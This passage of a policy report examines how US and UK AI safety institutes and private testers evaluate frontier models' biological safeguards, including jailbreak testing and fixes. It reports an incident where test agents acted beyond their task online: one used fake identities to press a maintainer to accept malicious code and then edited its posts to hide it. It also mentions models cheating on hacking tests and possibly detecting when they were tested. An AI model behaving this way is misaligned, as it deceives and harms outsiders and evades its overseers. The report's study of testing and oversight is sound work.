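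CAISI kept those questions private but published the scores, the names of the tests and a description of each, which shows that a tester can keep its questions secret and still be open about nearly everything else. It had also fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not choose the ones that made DeepSeek look weak.

Classification restricts officials more tightly. CAISI does some of its work in classified settings, where even a test question may reveal what the government knows about a weapon. Publishing only the verdict can also help an adversary, who could infer from a poor safety result on a secret test that the model knows things beyond the textbooks. But NIST assigns CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations, so classification cannot explain all the missing results. Governments can also publish conclusions drawn from secret evidence. In October 2023 the British government took what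 UK AISI's chair called an "unusual step" by releasing an analysis of AI risks that included an assessment by its intelligence agencies.

The companies' interests are harder to judge because the agreements are not public. A developer has reason to keep an unreleased model's abilities from its rivals, though that reason mostly disappears at launch. It may also dislike being ranked, or having a government publicly disagree with its system card. An institute that depends on voluntary access has to take these concerns seriously.

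Private evaluators depend on the same goodwill, and some of them have published anyway. SecureBio's report on its April test of GPT-5.5 gave the results, the dates of access and the filter setting. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* has the most bearing on government verdicts. Anthropic gave METR non-public material about its argument that the risk from automated research was very low, and METR published its conclusion that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. The subject was not biology, and two examples don't show that every company would agree, especially since refusals leave no public trace. Still, they show that evaluators can sometimes publish criticism and keep a company's cooperation.

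Officials may also fear that people will treat a published result as a safety certificate. AISI tried to prevent this with a disclaimer in 2024. Withholding the result does not remove that risk if the company's own model card mentions the test.

### What could come out safely

Each reason for withholding information applies to only part of a test. The table compares four partial disclosures that other testers or developers have already made.

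| Disclosure | Existing example | What a reader learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and access | SecureBio on GPT-5.5 | How long testers had, with which version and filters | The questions |
| Method | AISI's 2024 baseline | The number and type of questions, who the experts were and how marking worked | The questions and answers |
| Verdict | METR on Anthropic's risk report | Whether an outsider accepts the developer's conclusion | The company's private evidence |
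| Redacted report | Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 | Most of the reasoning | The removed passages and how much they matter |

Dates and access are the easiest to publish, because they reveal no classified method and are of little commercial value after the launch.

Redaction works less well for biology reports because the most sensitive evidence would probably be the evidence that decided the verdict. When Anthropic published its February 2026 report with one appendix blacked out, readers could see that something was missing but not whether the argument depended on it. If a government redacted a biology report in this way, a scientist from outside the institute with clearance could read the full version and state publicly whether the remaining text gives a fair picture.

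A verdict is the most useful of the four to the public and the most awkward for the institute. If officials published only when they agreed with the company, readers would soon take silence as disagreement. To avoid this, the institute would have to promise, before seeing any results, to publish a statement on every model it tests, and the companies would have to accept that as a condition of testing.

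Such a statement could be very short. For an imaginary model, it might read: "We had a version without safeguards from 3 to 24 March. We ran question sets and agent tasks, and six specialists worked with the model for two days each. We agree with the developer that the model is below its threshold for new weapons. Our confidence is low because we ran no trial with people." This contains no biology that an attacker could use. Readers would still have to trust that the questions were good, but they would know what the institute had concluded and how much work it had done to reach that conclusion.

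## Have government findings changed a safeguard or a release?

Government testers have got developers to change their safeguards against biological misuse, and the best-documented cases date from 2025. No public case shows a government biology test delaying, limiting or stopping a release. There is also no public case of a government tester and a developer disagreeing about a model's biological ability, though any such disagreement may have gone unpublished.

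### The documented fixes

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025, describe the companies' work with the two institutes. Much of the work was a search for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's protections on many different requests.

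The table compares these accounts with two cases from 2026. One is UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, which OpenAI described in the model's system card. SecureBio, a private tester, reported the other in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Safeguards tested | Tester | Access | Problems found | Changes | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, May to August 2025 | UK AISI | Prototypes, helpful-only models, internal rules on biological misuse, the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models | More than a dozen detailed reports | Fixes to products and enforcement, more training for some filters | Yes, in repeated rounds |
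| Anthropic's filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, by September 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Versions from unprotected to fully protected, design documents, live filter scores | No total, but five types described | Patches, better detection and one redesign | Testers kept receiving newer versions, but Anthropic gave no results |
| GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, April 2026 | UK AISI | A near-final version, one with fewer refusals, and test requests from OpenAI | One universal jailbreak, after six hours of expert work | Several updates | Not completed, because of a configuration problem |
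| GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards, October to November 2026 | SecureBio (private) | Versions with all, some and none of the safeguards | One main weakness, in the model's own refusals | An updated version | Yes, and it refused every request on that test |

UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 is the strongest evidence that a government test can improve a biological safeguard. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The teams met about once a week, and the work continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

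Some of the problems were in the product around the model. ChatGPT Agent could browse the web, run code and read a user's files, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), so harmful material could enter and leave it in more ways than with an ordinary chatbot. UK AISI found settings that let such material through without triggering OpenAI's checks. An exam or a test of the model alone would have missed these settings.

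OpenAI also reported UK AISI's judgment that the full system of safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. This judgment is relative to the original safeguards, so the public cannot tell from it whether the final ones were strong enough for GPT-5. OpenAI was treating the model's reasoning version as "High capability" in biology, the level at which a model might meaningfully help a novice with a known threat.

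OpenAI might have found some of the problems without government testing. It ran three other test campaigns on its biological safeguards, totalling more than 5,000 hours. VentureBeat reported that 16 researchers with relevant PhDs made 110 attempts to get past ChatGPT Agent's protections, and that 16 of those attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds.

UK AISI had the advantage of being able to read the monitoring models' reasoning, switch off individual protections, and continue testing where OpenAI would have banned an ordinary user. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures would have been much harder for an attacker to find. The dozen or more reports therefore overstate how exposed the public was, but they show what testers can find when they do not have to spend most of their time getting past the outer defences.

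Anthropic gave no total, but it described one substantial change. After the government testers built a universal jailbreak that its filters did not detect, the company restructured the safeguard instead of blocking only that attack. A redesign takes far more work than a patch, so it is hard to dismiss as a gesture. Another of the findings was still unresolved when Anthropic published its account. The company did not sort the findings by subject, though it had strengthened the protections on Opus 4 because of concern about weapons, including biological ones.

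Both accounts come from the companies. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. That suggests UK AISI was content with those posts, but it did not add its own list of what it had found or what remained unfixed.

### Fewer biology cases in 2026

There is less public evidence for 2026 that government testing led to fixes in biology safeguards. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI wrote that experts who kept trying could get past the model's own refusals on biology. It said a separate filter caught the important cases, and the final version blocked every serious jailbreak the testers had verified. OpenAI did not name the experts, so readers cannot tell whether any worked for a government.

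In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credited SecureBio with testing the model's biological safeguards and four private organisations with trying to break its protections more generally. SecureBio found that the protected version refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card reports no government finding about the biological safeguards. It mentions UK AISI in connection with a different subject, how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. The institute may still have tested the biological safeguards, since OpenAI had called that work an ongoing collaboration a year earlier.

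UK AISI was still breaking biological safeguards in 2026. In May, a New York Times reporter was present when four AISI experts got a chatbot to give instructions for a biological weapon. The newspaper withheld the model's name for safety reasons. It did not mention a fix for that model, so the case shows a weakness but not that anyone corrected it.

Some developers of open biology models, which anyone can download, leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI has also tested this safeguard, and reported in October 2026 that it works well for protein models but that further training by someone else may undo it. The finding is useful to anyone planning to release such a model, but the test did not involve a finished product that could be fixed.

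### A fix that the tester could not check

The GPT-5.5 case concerned hacking, but the same problem could arise just as easily in biology. UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the version it sent to UK AISI had a configuration problem. UK AISI could not verify that the final protections worked, and OpenAI released the model without that verification.

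In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public was left relying on OpenAI's word. He accepted that the updated safeguards might be strong and that monitoring and account bans add protection, but objected that outside testers could not confirm this and that the company had no duty to listen to them.

OpenAI had some evidence from separate external red-teamers, who found that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. But they were checking attacks they had found themselves. Replaying UK AISI's attack would probably have taken less than the six hours needed to invent it, so a short delay might have been enough for a basic check. Looking for a new attack on the updated safeguards would have taken longer.

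SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra went better. SecureBio received the model on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. An early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests on one of SecureBio's misuse tests. OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused them all. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

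The weakness was less serious than it may sound, because OpenAI had repaired a backup layer and every version with the full safeguards had refused those requests throughout. Still, anyone can read what SecureBio found, when, and whether the repair worked on the same test. Neither institute has published such an account for a biological safeguard on a named American model.

A fix that passes a retest can still fail against an attack developed months later, so safeguard testing has to continue after launch. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that creates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Tests that ended in August 2025 could not have covered it.

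### Have testers and developers disagreed about biology?

One government finding about a named American model's biological ability became public in 2026, through OpenAI. CAISI, working with other parts of the US government, tested whether a near-final version of GPT-5.5 and another version with fewer refusals could give biology experts technical help in imagined scenarios relevant to national security. The tests did not indicate "a broad increase" in such abilities compared with a helpful-only GPT-5.

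After knowledge tests on which GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert, SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained "a critical biosecurity consideration".

Both findings could be right. CAISI measured the change since GPT-5, a model from eight months earlier, and a model can be worrying without being much more worrying than GPT-5. A large increase in one area would be consistent with "no broad increase". CAISI also compared a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals against an older model with its refusals removed. If GPT-5.5 still declined some requests, the comparison would have understated its ability. OpenAI published no scores from CAISI's test, so outsiders cannot check these explanations.

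Neither finding contradicts OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.5 as High capability in biology and turn on the matching safeguards. No government tester has published a criticism on biology comparable to METR's criticism of Anthropic's argument about automated research.

This silence is weak evidence of agreement. UK AISI rarely names models when it publishes biology results. Its chemistry and biology team instead shares findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). The team would normally raise a disagreement the same way, and the developer could settle it privately or leave it out of the system card.

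An institute may also answer a different question from the developer, so their conclusions cannot really conflict. CAISI's finding on GPT-5.5 was about change since an older model, while OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-5.5 reached a fixed threshold.

Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI published two unflattering results, UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak and the failed attempt to verify the fix. Its GPT-6 Astra card also included the institute's warnings that it had limited time and did not finish some of its tests. A company that publishes this might well publish a disagreement about biology too, but these examples come from one company and don't concern biology.

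When the public hears nothing about a test, the chance that the testers disagreed with the developer could even be slightly higher than average. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers disagree with the developer about 10 of every 100 models, and that the public hears about half of the agreements but only a fifth of the disagreements, because developers prefer to report good news. The public would then hear nothing about 45 agreements and eight disagreements, so about 15% of the unreported results would be disagreements. If agreements and disagreements were equally likely to become public, the share would be 10%.

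### Has a biology test changed a release?

UK AISI says its chemistry and biology findings inform decisions about deployment, but it has not publicly named a release that changed as a result. The known restrictions imposed because of biological risk came from the developers' own policies. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards because of a threshold it had set itself, and OpenAI limits the most sensitive biological capabilities of GPT-5.6 to users it trusts.

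However, it can be hard to tell a changed safeguard from a changed release. ChatGPT Agent launched in July 2025 with fixes that UK AISI's work had prompted. VentureBeat reported that engineers used outside red-teamers' findings to write and deploy fixes before the launch. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI would have launched sooner without them. A developer could delay a launch by a week to fix a vulnerability that a government had found, and outsiders would not know about the delay.

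The US government openly influenced who received new models in 2026, but its main concern was hacking. At the government's request, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners. It continued testing the model's safeguards during that period, so the restriction also gave testers more time before the wider launch. No biology test is known to have led to a similar restriction.

The limits on new models came from officials who could pressure companies in other ways, such as through export controls. No public account attributes the limits to a CAISI biology test. CAISI's findings could influence such a decision in future, because it also tests biology and belongs to the department that imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. But no precedent in biology shows how bad a result would have to be to prompt limits.

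UK AISI's findings have not visibly delayed a release, even when they concerned hacking. According to The New York Times, Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public when the institute published its results on the model. Callahan (2026) reported in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*, on the trade site Forkast, that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and that OpenAI released it anyway. The implication that OpenAI ignored the finding may be unfair, because the company says it reproduces, fixes and retests reported jailbreaks, but the decision to launch was still OpenAI's.

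### Is finding faults enough to be an outside check?

UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, and its supporters can reasonably say that this is what an outside check is for. The testers had no product to sell, they found problems that remained after the companies' own work, and at least one of those problems forced a redesign. Developers have also kept giving the institute their models. UK AISI attributes this to the rigour of its tests, and a tester that only praised the models would be of little practical use to developers.

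Similarly, financial auditors often find errors that a company corrects before investors see its accounts. People don't generally think these private corrections make the auditor less independent. On this view, the fixes of 2025 are what a working check would produce, and the public benefits from them even without reading about them.

A financial auditor corrects a company's accounts in private, but also signs an opinion on the finished accounts that investors can read. UK AISI's private corrections are well documented for 2025, but the closest equivalent to a signed opinion is its view, relayed by OpenAI, that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Letting a government tester attack safeguards before release probably improves them. People relying on those safeguards still need to know how long the released version withstood attack, and whether that is long enough for the risks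 that concern them.

Finding a fault in every model also does not show how the models differ. The effort needed to find it is more informative. UK AISI defeated one model's biological safeguards in ten minutes, but another's took more than seven hours. When UK government officials announced these results, they acknowledged that protection still varies between companies. According to Transformer, UK AISI said the difference usually depends on how much effort and money a company has put into its safeguards.

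If that is right, the weaker companies could do better by spending more. UK AISI kept the two models anonymous, so customers cannot choose the better-protected one, and the company whose model was broken in ten minutes faces no public pressure to improve. Publishing how long each named model took to break, after the developer has had time to fix the problem, would give companies a reason to spend more without revealing the method of attack.

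## Do the institutes check companies or inform the state?

Both institutes describe their work mostly as advice to help a government understand AI well enough to act. They keep models anonymous and correct developers in private, which is normal for an adviser but would be odd for an inspector. Their officials also claim that the institutes are an independent check on companies. That claim has better support for the UK institute than for the US one, and the public sees little of the checking in either country.

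### What the institutes are for

In the paper that founded UK AISI in November 2023, the UK government argued that good AI policy required governments to understand the technology better. It gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced systems, doing safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. It also said the institute would not designate any system "safe", a judgement people might expect from an inspector.

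A year later, Ilott and Leung described the institute's mission as "to equip governments with an empirical understanding" of how safe advanced AI is. By then the institute had evaluated 16 models. They wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a particular model. Governments could use the results to decide whether, when and how to intervene.

The institute's early terms for developers were just as cautious. In February 2024 AISI said it gave them feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy". Researchers might reasonably attach that condition to findings they share with a partner, but an accountant could hardly do so in an assurance report.

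In the US, NIST wrote in May 2026 that CAISI's agreements support voluntary product improvements and "a clear understanding in government" of AI capabilities and international competition. The commerce secretary had also made CAISI the main point of contact for industry. Chris Fall, then its director, said the work was in the public interest, but NIST did not promise in the announcement to share any results with the public.

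The founders of the British institute also wanted it to check companies. They complained that most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies, where no outsider could verify the results, and they wanted "publicly accountable evaluations" free of commercial pressure. Nobody has formally dropped that aim, so readers have to judge from the institute's record which purpose comes first.

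### What governments do with the knowledge

UK AISI has worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI. The institute signed cooperation agreements with Australia and Germany in May and June 2026, and in July it met other institutes in Seoul to compare testing methods. A government with its own testers can bring its own measurements to such talks instead of repeating what companies have told it.

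A government can also act on a biology result without asking anything of a developer. If its testers find that beginners do much better in a laboratory with a chatbot's help, officials could tighten checks on who buys certain supplies, train hospital laboratories to spot unusual infections, or buy more medicines. These measures would help against every model, including those that anyone can download, which no safeguard test can protect. This is the best argument for treating state capacity as the institutes' main product.

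Britain's largest investment of this kind in biology is a new non-profit body that will use frontier AI to defend against biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced it on 24 October. Its first projects will be to detect new threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will work with Britain's public health, animal health and defence science agencies. The announcement does not give it the job of testing models for danger.

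The lab's headline figure of up to £300 million includes £100 million of government money. OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing time, credits for using its models, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Credits usually cost a company less to supply than their face value, so the lab will probably cost its backers well below £300 million.

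The government has not said that UK AISI's tests led to the lab, though the announcement mentions the same worry, that AI could lower barriers to harmful activity. No minister in either country has publicly named a decision that a biology test changed. Such decisions may well exist, since governments rarely explain which briefing prompted which policy. But the evidence that the institutes build state capacity is mostly their stated aims and how they distribute results.

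The lab also gives the British government a reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models UK AISI tests. None of the announced support goes to the institute, which belongs to a different department from the one that announced the lab. But a minister might hesitate to publish a harsh finding about Anthropic because the lab runs partly on Anthropic's credits. There is no sign that this has happened, and the lab is only weeks old.

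### The case for a real outside check

People who see the institutes as a genuine check can point to advantages that developers, and most private testers, do not have.

The institutes have nothing to sell. In October 2024 UK AISI wrote that outside evaluators get legitimacy from their independence and "absence of conflicts of interest", including when they choose which risks to test. It has used that freedom to make chemical and biological misuse a priority from the start, and it was still publishing on biology in October 2026. However, it has less freedom to choose which models it tests.

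UK AISI also runs joint projects with the companies. It says it expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began one with Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft project covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, the same subjects on which an outside checker would have to judge Microsoft. The institute would lose something if relations with a partner went bad, even though a research partner is not a paying client.

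Governments also hold secret information about threats. The UK government has even said that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these need very sensitive knowledge. Such knowledge would help most in interpreting results. If a model's score rises on three stages of a ten-stage task, the developer sees only the rise, while officials who know which stages past groups failed at can tell whether it matters.

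There is little public evidence that secret knowledge shapes the tests, since the detailed American biology results of 2024 came from public questions. CAISI's classified tests and UK AISI's recruits from the intelligence agencies may bring in much more of it, but outsiders can't tell how far it has shaped any particular test.

A government tester can warn ministers directly. UK AISI was to pass its findings to a central AI risk team in the same department, according to its founding paper. A private evaluator with a concern would have to publish it or find an official willing to listen.

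The warning's value depends on what the minister can do next. British ministers have no legal power to stop a release, so they could persuade, criticise in public or propose a law. American officials also have export controls, which they used against Anthropic in June 2026. A warning about biology would therefore be more useful in Washington, but the American centre has much less protection from the politicians who would receive it.

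### One finding, two audiences

Checking companies and informing the state support each other because they need much of the same staff, tools and experience. Rost argues that overseers must be able to evaluate for themselves whatever they oversee. A government that depends on a company's account of its model cannot check that account. Regular testing also gives staff practice in drawing out a model's full ability.

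Checking companies and informing the state conflict over who gets to read the results. In autumn 2024 UK AISI ran biology tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published none of the findings. Suppose the tests had shown that o1 was far better than earlier models at helping beginners rescue a failed experiment. Officials could have briefed allies, asked OpenAI for stronger filters and reviewed the rules for laboratory suppliers without publishing anything. A member of Parliament would then have had no way to learn from the tests whether OpenAI had rated its own model correctly.

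If the result had been reassuring, ministers would have known that an outside team agreed with OpenAI, but the public would still have had only OpenAI's account.

Secrecy may give ministers better information. A developer is probably more willing to hand over a version of its model without safeguards, and to talk frankly about the model's weaknesses, if the tester reports privately to officials. The size of this effect is unknown, but METR and SecureBio have published critical findings, which suggests it may be small.

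The two purposes would also lead an institute to run its tests differently:

| Choice | To inform the state | To check companies for the public | Practice so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models to test | Enough to follow the trend | Every major release | Those that developers supply |
| Who reads the results | Ministers, agencies and allies | Customers, investors and voters too | Mostly officials and the developer |
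| What to conclude | How fast abilities are growing | Whether the developer's verdict is right | Published trends, but no published verdict on a developer's biology threshold |
| Evidence of success | Better government decisions | Corrected safeguards and claims | Documented safeguard fixes, but no named policy decision |

In the first three rows, practice is closer to informing the state. In the last row it is closer to checking companies, because the best public evidence of any effect is companies' repairs to their safeguards in 2025. UK AISI seems to organise itself as an adviser to the state, but its clearest known successes have come from checking companies privately.

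### How independent are the institutes from politics?

UK AISI has been fairly stable. A Conservative government founded it, and it continued under Labour. After changing its name in 2025, it kept working on biology and on wider social effects, such as how AI persuades people.

UK AISI has also published unflattering results about named American models. On 28 September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The report came four days after news of the White House request about British testing, and a tester worried mainly about access might have waited. The finding concerned software attacks, though, and UK AISI has not published a comparable result about biology.

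Britain also has less to lose than the United States from criticising these companies, since the largest ones are American. But its government has its own interest in AI. In the founding paper, it expected better safety to "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI in the country, and the new lab depends on the companies' models.

The American centre has faced more direct control. It was most recently renamed after a September order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A new chain of command can affect a test, though a new name need not.

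In October 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three senior officials of the centre would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. Cairncross's office had also reportedly made the request about British testing.

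Administration officials also told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to a newspaper report relayed in Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Two of its assessments still came out in July, both on Chinese models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News.

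The public lost few biology results, because the centre was publishing hardly any. The loss of a safeguard matters more, because if an instruction from above can end publication, readers cannot assume the centre would be free to report a bad result about an American company.

The centre's published assessments concentrate on Chinese models, which raises the same doubt. This focus would suit a government that wanted to promote American companies, but it would also happen without that motive, because Chinese models are often free to download and come with no agreement limiting what the centre may say. A critical report on a named American model would help to show which explanation is right.

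Critics told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others said that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions but said in a statement that the president would ensure American leadership in the technology. In May, Fall had called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI.

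OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may want a stronger tester because good tests help it, or because it would rather deal with a familiar tester than an unfamiliar regulator. Either way, the request is some evidence against the idea that the tested companies fear the centre.

Staff also move between the companies and the institutes. UK AISI recruited some of its first leaders from DeepMind. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), presented this kind of background as a strength, praising a team with "direct experience of the frontiers of AI". People who have trained large models know where hidden abilities tend to show up, and a ban on hiring them would probably weaken the tests. But former employees may keep shares, friendships or hopes of returning. Accountants deal with this by keeping people off jobs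 in which they have a personal stake. An institute could do the same and publish the rule.

### Who checks the tester?

UK AISI had a serious failure of its own in July 2026, during a test of hacking ability. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published the next month, lists 19 unsanctioned actions that AI agents took on the real internet in ten of the 122 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

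In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

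Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one attempt, so Mythos 5 must have acted outside its task in nine of its 43 attempts, or about 21%. That is a poor estimate of how often it would act outside its task elsewhere. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents used, so the attempts influenced each other. The institute had also switched off the developers' hacking filters and, by mistake, given some agents a task that seemed impossible by the intended route.

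Some of the causes were ordinary lapses. The institute had given the agents open internet access and had not told them to leave real people alone. Nobody was watching the attempts live. General security monitoring detected the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when data left a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff shut everything down within about an hour. A week earlier, UK AISI had reported finding cheating in all its hacking tests. Cheating in a simulation is much less serious than attacking strangers, but it was a sign that models were looking for routes their testers had not intended.

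When AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, it promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better test design. On 1 October AISI said it had made all three changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre is also part of the British government, so its help was not an outside review.

The institute turned to METR for that, and in August the two were still discussing the scope. By 26 October the institute's list of publications included a second in-house analysis but no review by METR. METR would bring expertise and, unlike the institute, has published criticism of a developer's reasoning. But the two organisations have worked together before, on demonstrations for the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. METR (2026) also reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes that the attackers reached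 no sensitive information, and a first scan found no sign that agents in its own tests had attacked outsiders.

Anthropic, whose model was tested, said that it would also use the institute's records to assess how the model had behaved. It had already found four incidents involving a similar mistake in hacking tests built by one of its outside partners, where a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet.

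Anthropic and the institute later publicly disagreed about part of the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they differed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. The institute can evidently publicly dispute a developer's account, at least when its own conduct is also in question.

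The risk was probably smaller in biology. The institute said that all its other tests already had detailed controls on internet access, and a model answering exam questions cannot contact anyone. But a biology team also holds expert-written questions, methods of defeating safeguards and access to models with their refusals removed, and a leak of any of these could help an attacker.

If a similar failure stopped biology testing, ministers would have to rely on the developers, the Americans or private evaluators until the institute resumed. Rost counts redundancy as a requirement of resilient oversight.

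Parliament can question the minister responsible for UK AISI, and Congress has begun to question the American centre. Legislators can find out how much an institute spends and why it stopped publishing, but they would struggle to judge the quality of its biology questions without security-cleared scientists of their own. After the July incident, outsiders could examine a detailed account of what had gone wrong, partly because the agents had left traces on a public website. A badly written biology test leaves no such traces, so the institute would have to find the error itself or show the test to someone who could.

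## Would private evaluators or legal powers give stronger assurance?

Private evaluators publish more about the biological abilities of named American models than either government institute does, but a company can decline to invite them. Laws could make access compulsory and attach consequences to a bad result. The European Union has such powers, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. No British or US federal law requires developers to submit models for biological testing before release.

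The seven questions for judging a government test, from who pays to what follows from a fail, apply equally to these alternatives.

### Who does the private biology work?

Developers hire some outsiders to help with their own tests and invite others to reach an independent view. A system card may mention both, so readers can easily miss the difference.

Anthropic hired outside firms for its 2025 uplift trial, but decided itself what the results meant for its own threshold. According to *Human uplift trials* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan on paper. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The staffing companies Sepal AI and Mercor supplied the participants, and Deloitte, one of the world's largest audit firms, was hired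 to mark the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it compared.

OpenAI also uses outside evaluators. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's description of a test in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own with harmless organisms.

SecureBio helped Anthropic develop some of its virology tests, while for OpenAI it tests unreleased models and publishes its own reports. Its principles for model assessment set unusually clear terms for this second role. SecureBio says it asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing from others, and discloses which. It never accepts money that depends on the result. It asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will get and another without filters or safety training. A developer can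 refuse, but SecureBio promises to state publicly when its access was too limited.

SecureBio also chooses its methods and writes its own report. The developer sees the report first and can point out confidential business information, but it cannot remove an unfavourable result. SecureBio withholds anything that could help an attacker and tells readers whether the omissions affect its conclusions. NIST's public account of CAISI's agreements does not settle most of these points.

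SecureBio's record suggests that the terms hold in practice, at least with OpenAI. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI still gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra later.

The test of GPT-6.2 Astra also shows how good private evaluators' access can be. SecureBio ran ReproBAIT, the test it wrote with UK AISI, on a version of the model without safeguards. The researchers who introduced ReproBAIT in October did not have that kind of access. The version without safeguards reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the original tools' performance. On exams, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra in virology and worse in molecular biology, and SecureBio saw no distinct step change in biological ability.

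Private testing gives weaker assurance on the other questions. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after receiving GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI controlled the launch date. SecureBio set no pass mark, so its report compares the model with experts and earlier models without concluding whether it is safe enough. The public summary came out on 2 December, 15 days after the model's release, so anyone who had to decide about the model at launch had only OpenAI's account.

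### What does a company's right to edit change?

The terms of METR's agreement with Anthropic are also documented, although the agreement covers a model's ability to do AI research, not biology. METR (2026) explains that it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 without payment and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card.

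The sign-off means that Anthropic could not publish a summary METR disagreed with, but readers cannot tell what changed between the draft and the final version. Anthropic might have corrected two technical errors or softened the main conclusion. Under SecureBio's terms, the developer has less influence over the wording because it can only identify confidential material.

The short agreed summary in the system card is less of a problem because METR can also publish elsewhere. It published a longer independent assessment of AI research at Anthropic on 5 November, four days before the release of Mythos 5.2, and an earlier METR review had criticised the company's reasoning about automated research.

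METR's access was still limited. Its observations on Mythos 5.2 concern an early version and date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR (2026) noted in its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. A biology evaluator working on the same terms could produce useful findings without establishing whether a model had reached CB-2.

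No outsider is known to have checked that question for Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* agreed, from the public evidence, that the model was probably below CB-2. But its reviewers found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had not asked a third party to assess the model's chemical and biological abilities or verify the verdict. As a less demanding minimum, they suggested that an outsider read all the private evidence, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. This would not require new biology tests.

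The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from August 2026, reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body that oversees Anthropic's mission, can now demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports but had not asked for one.

### Could a market for private checks work?

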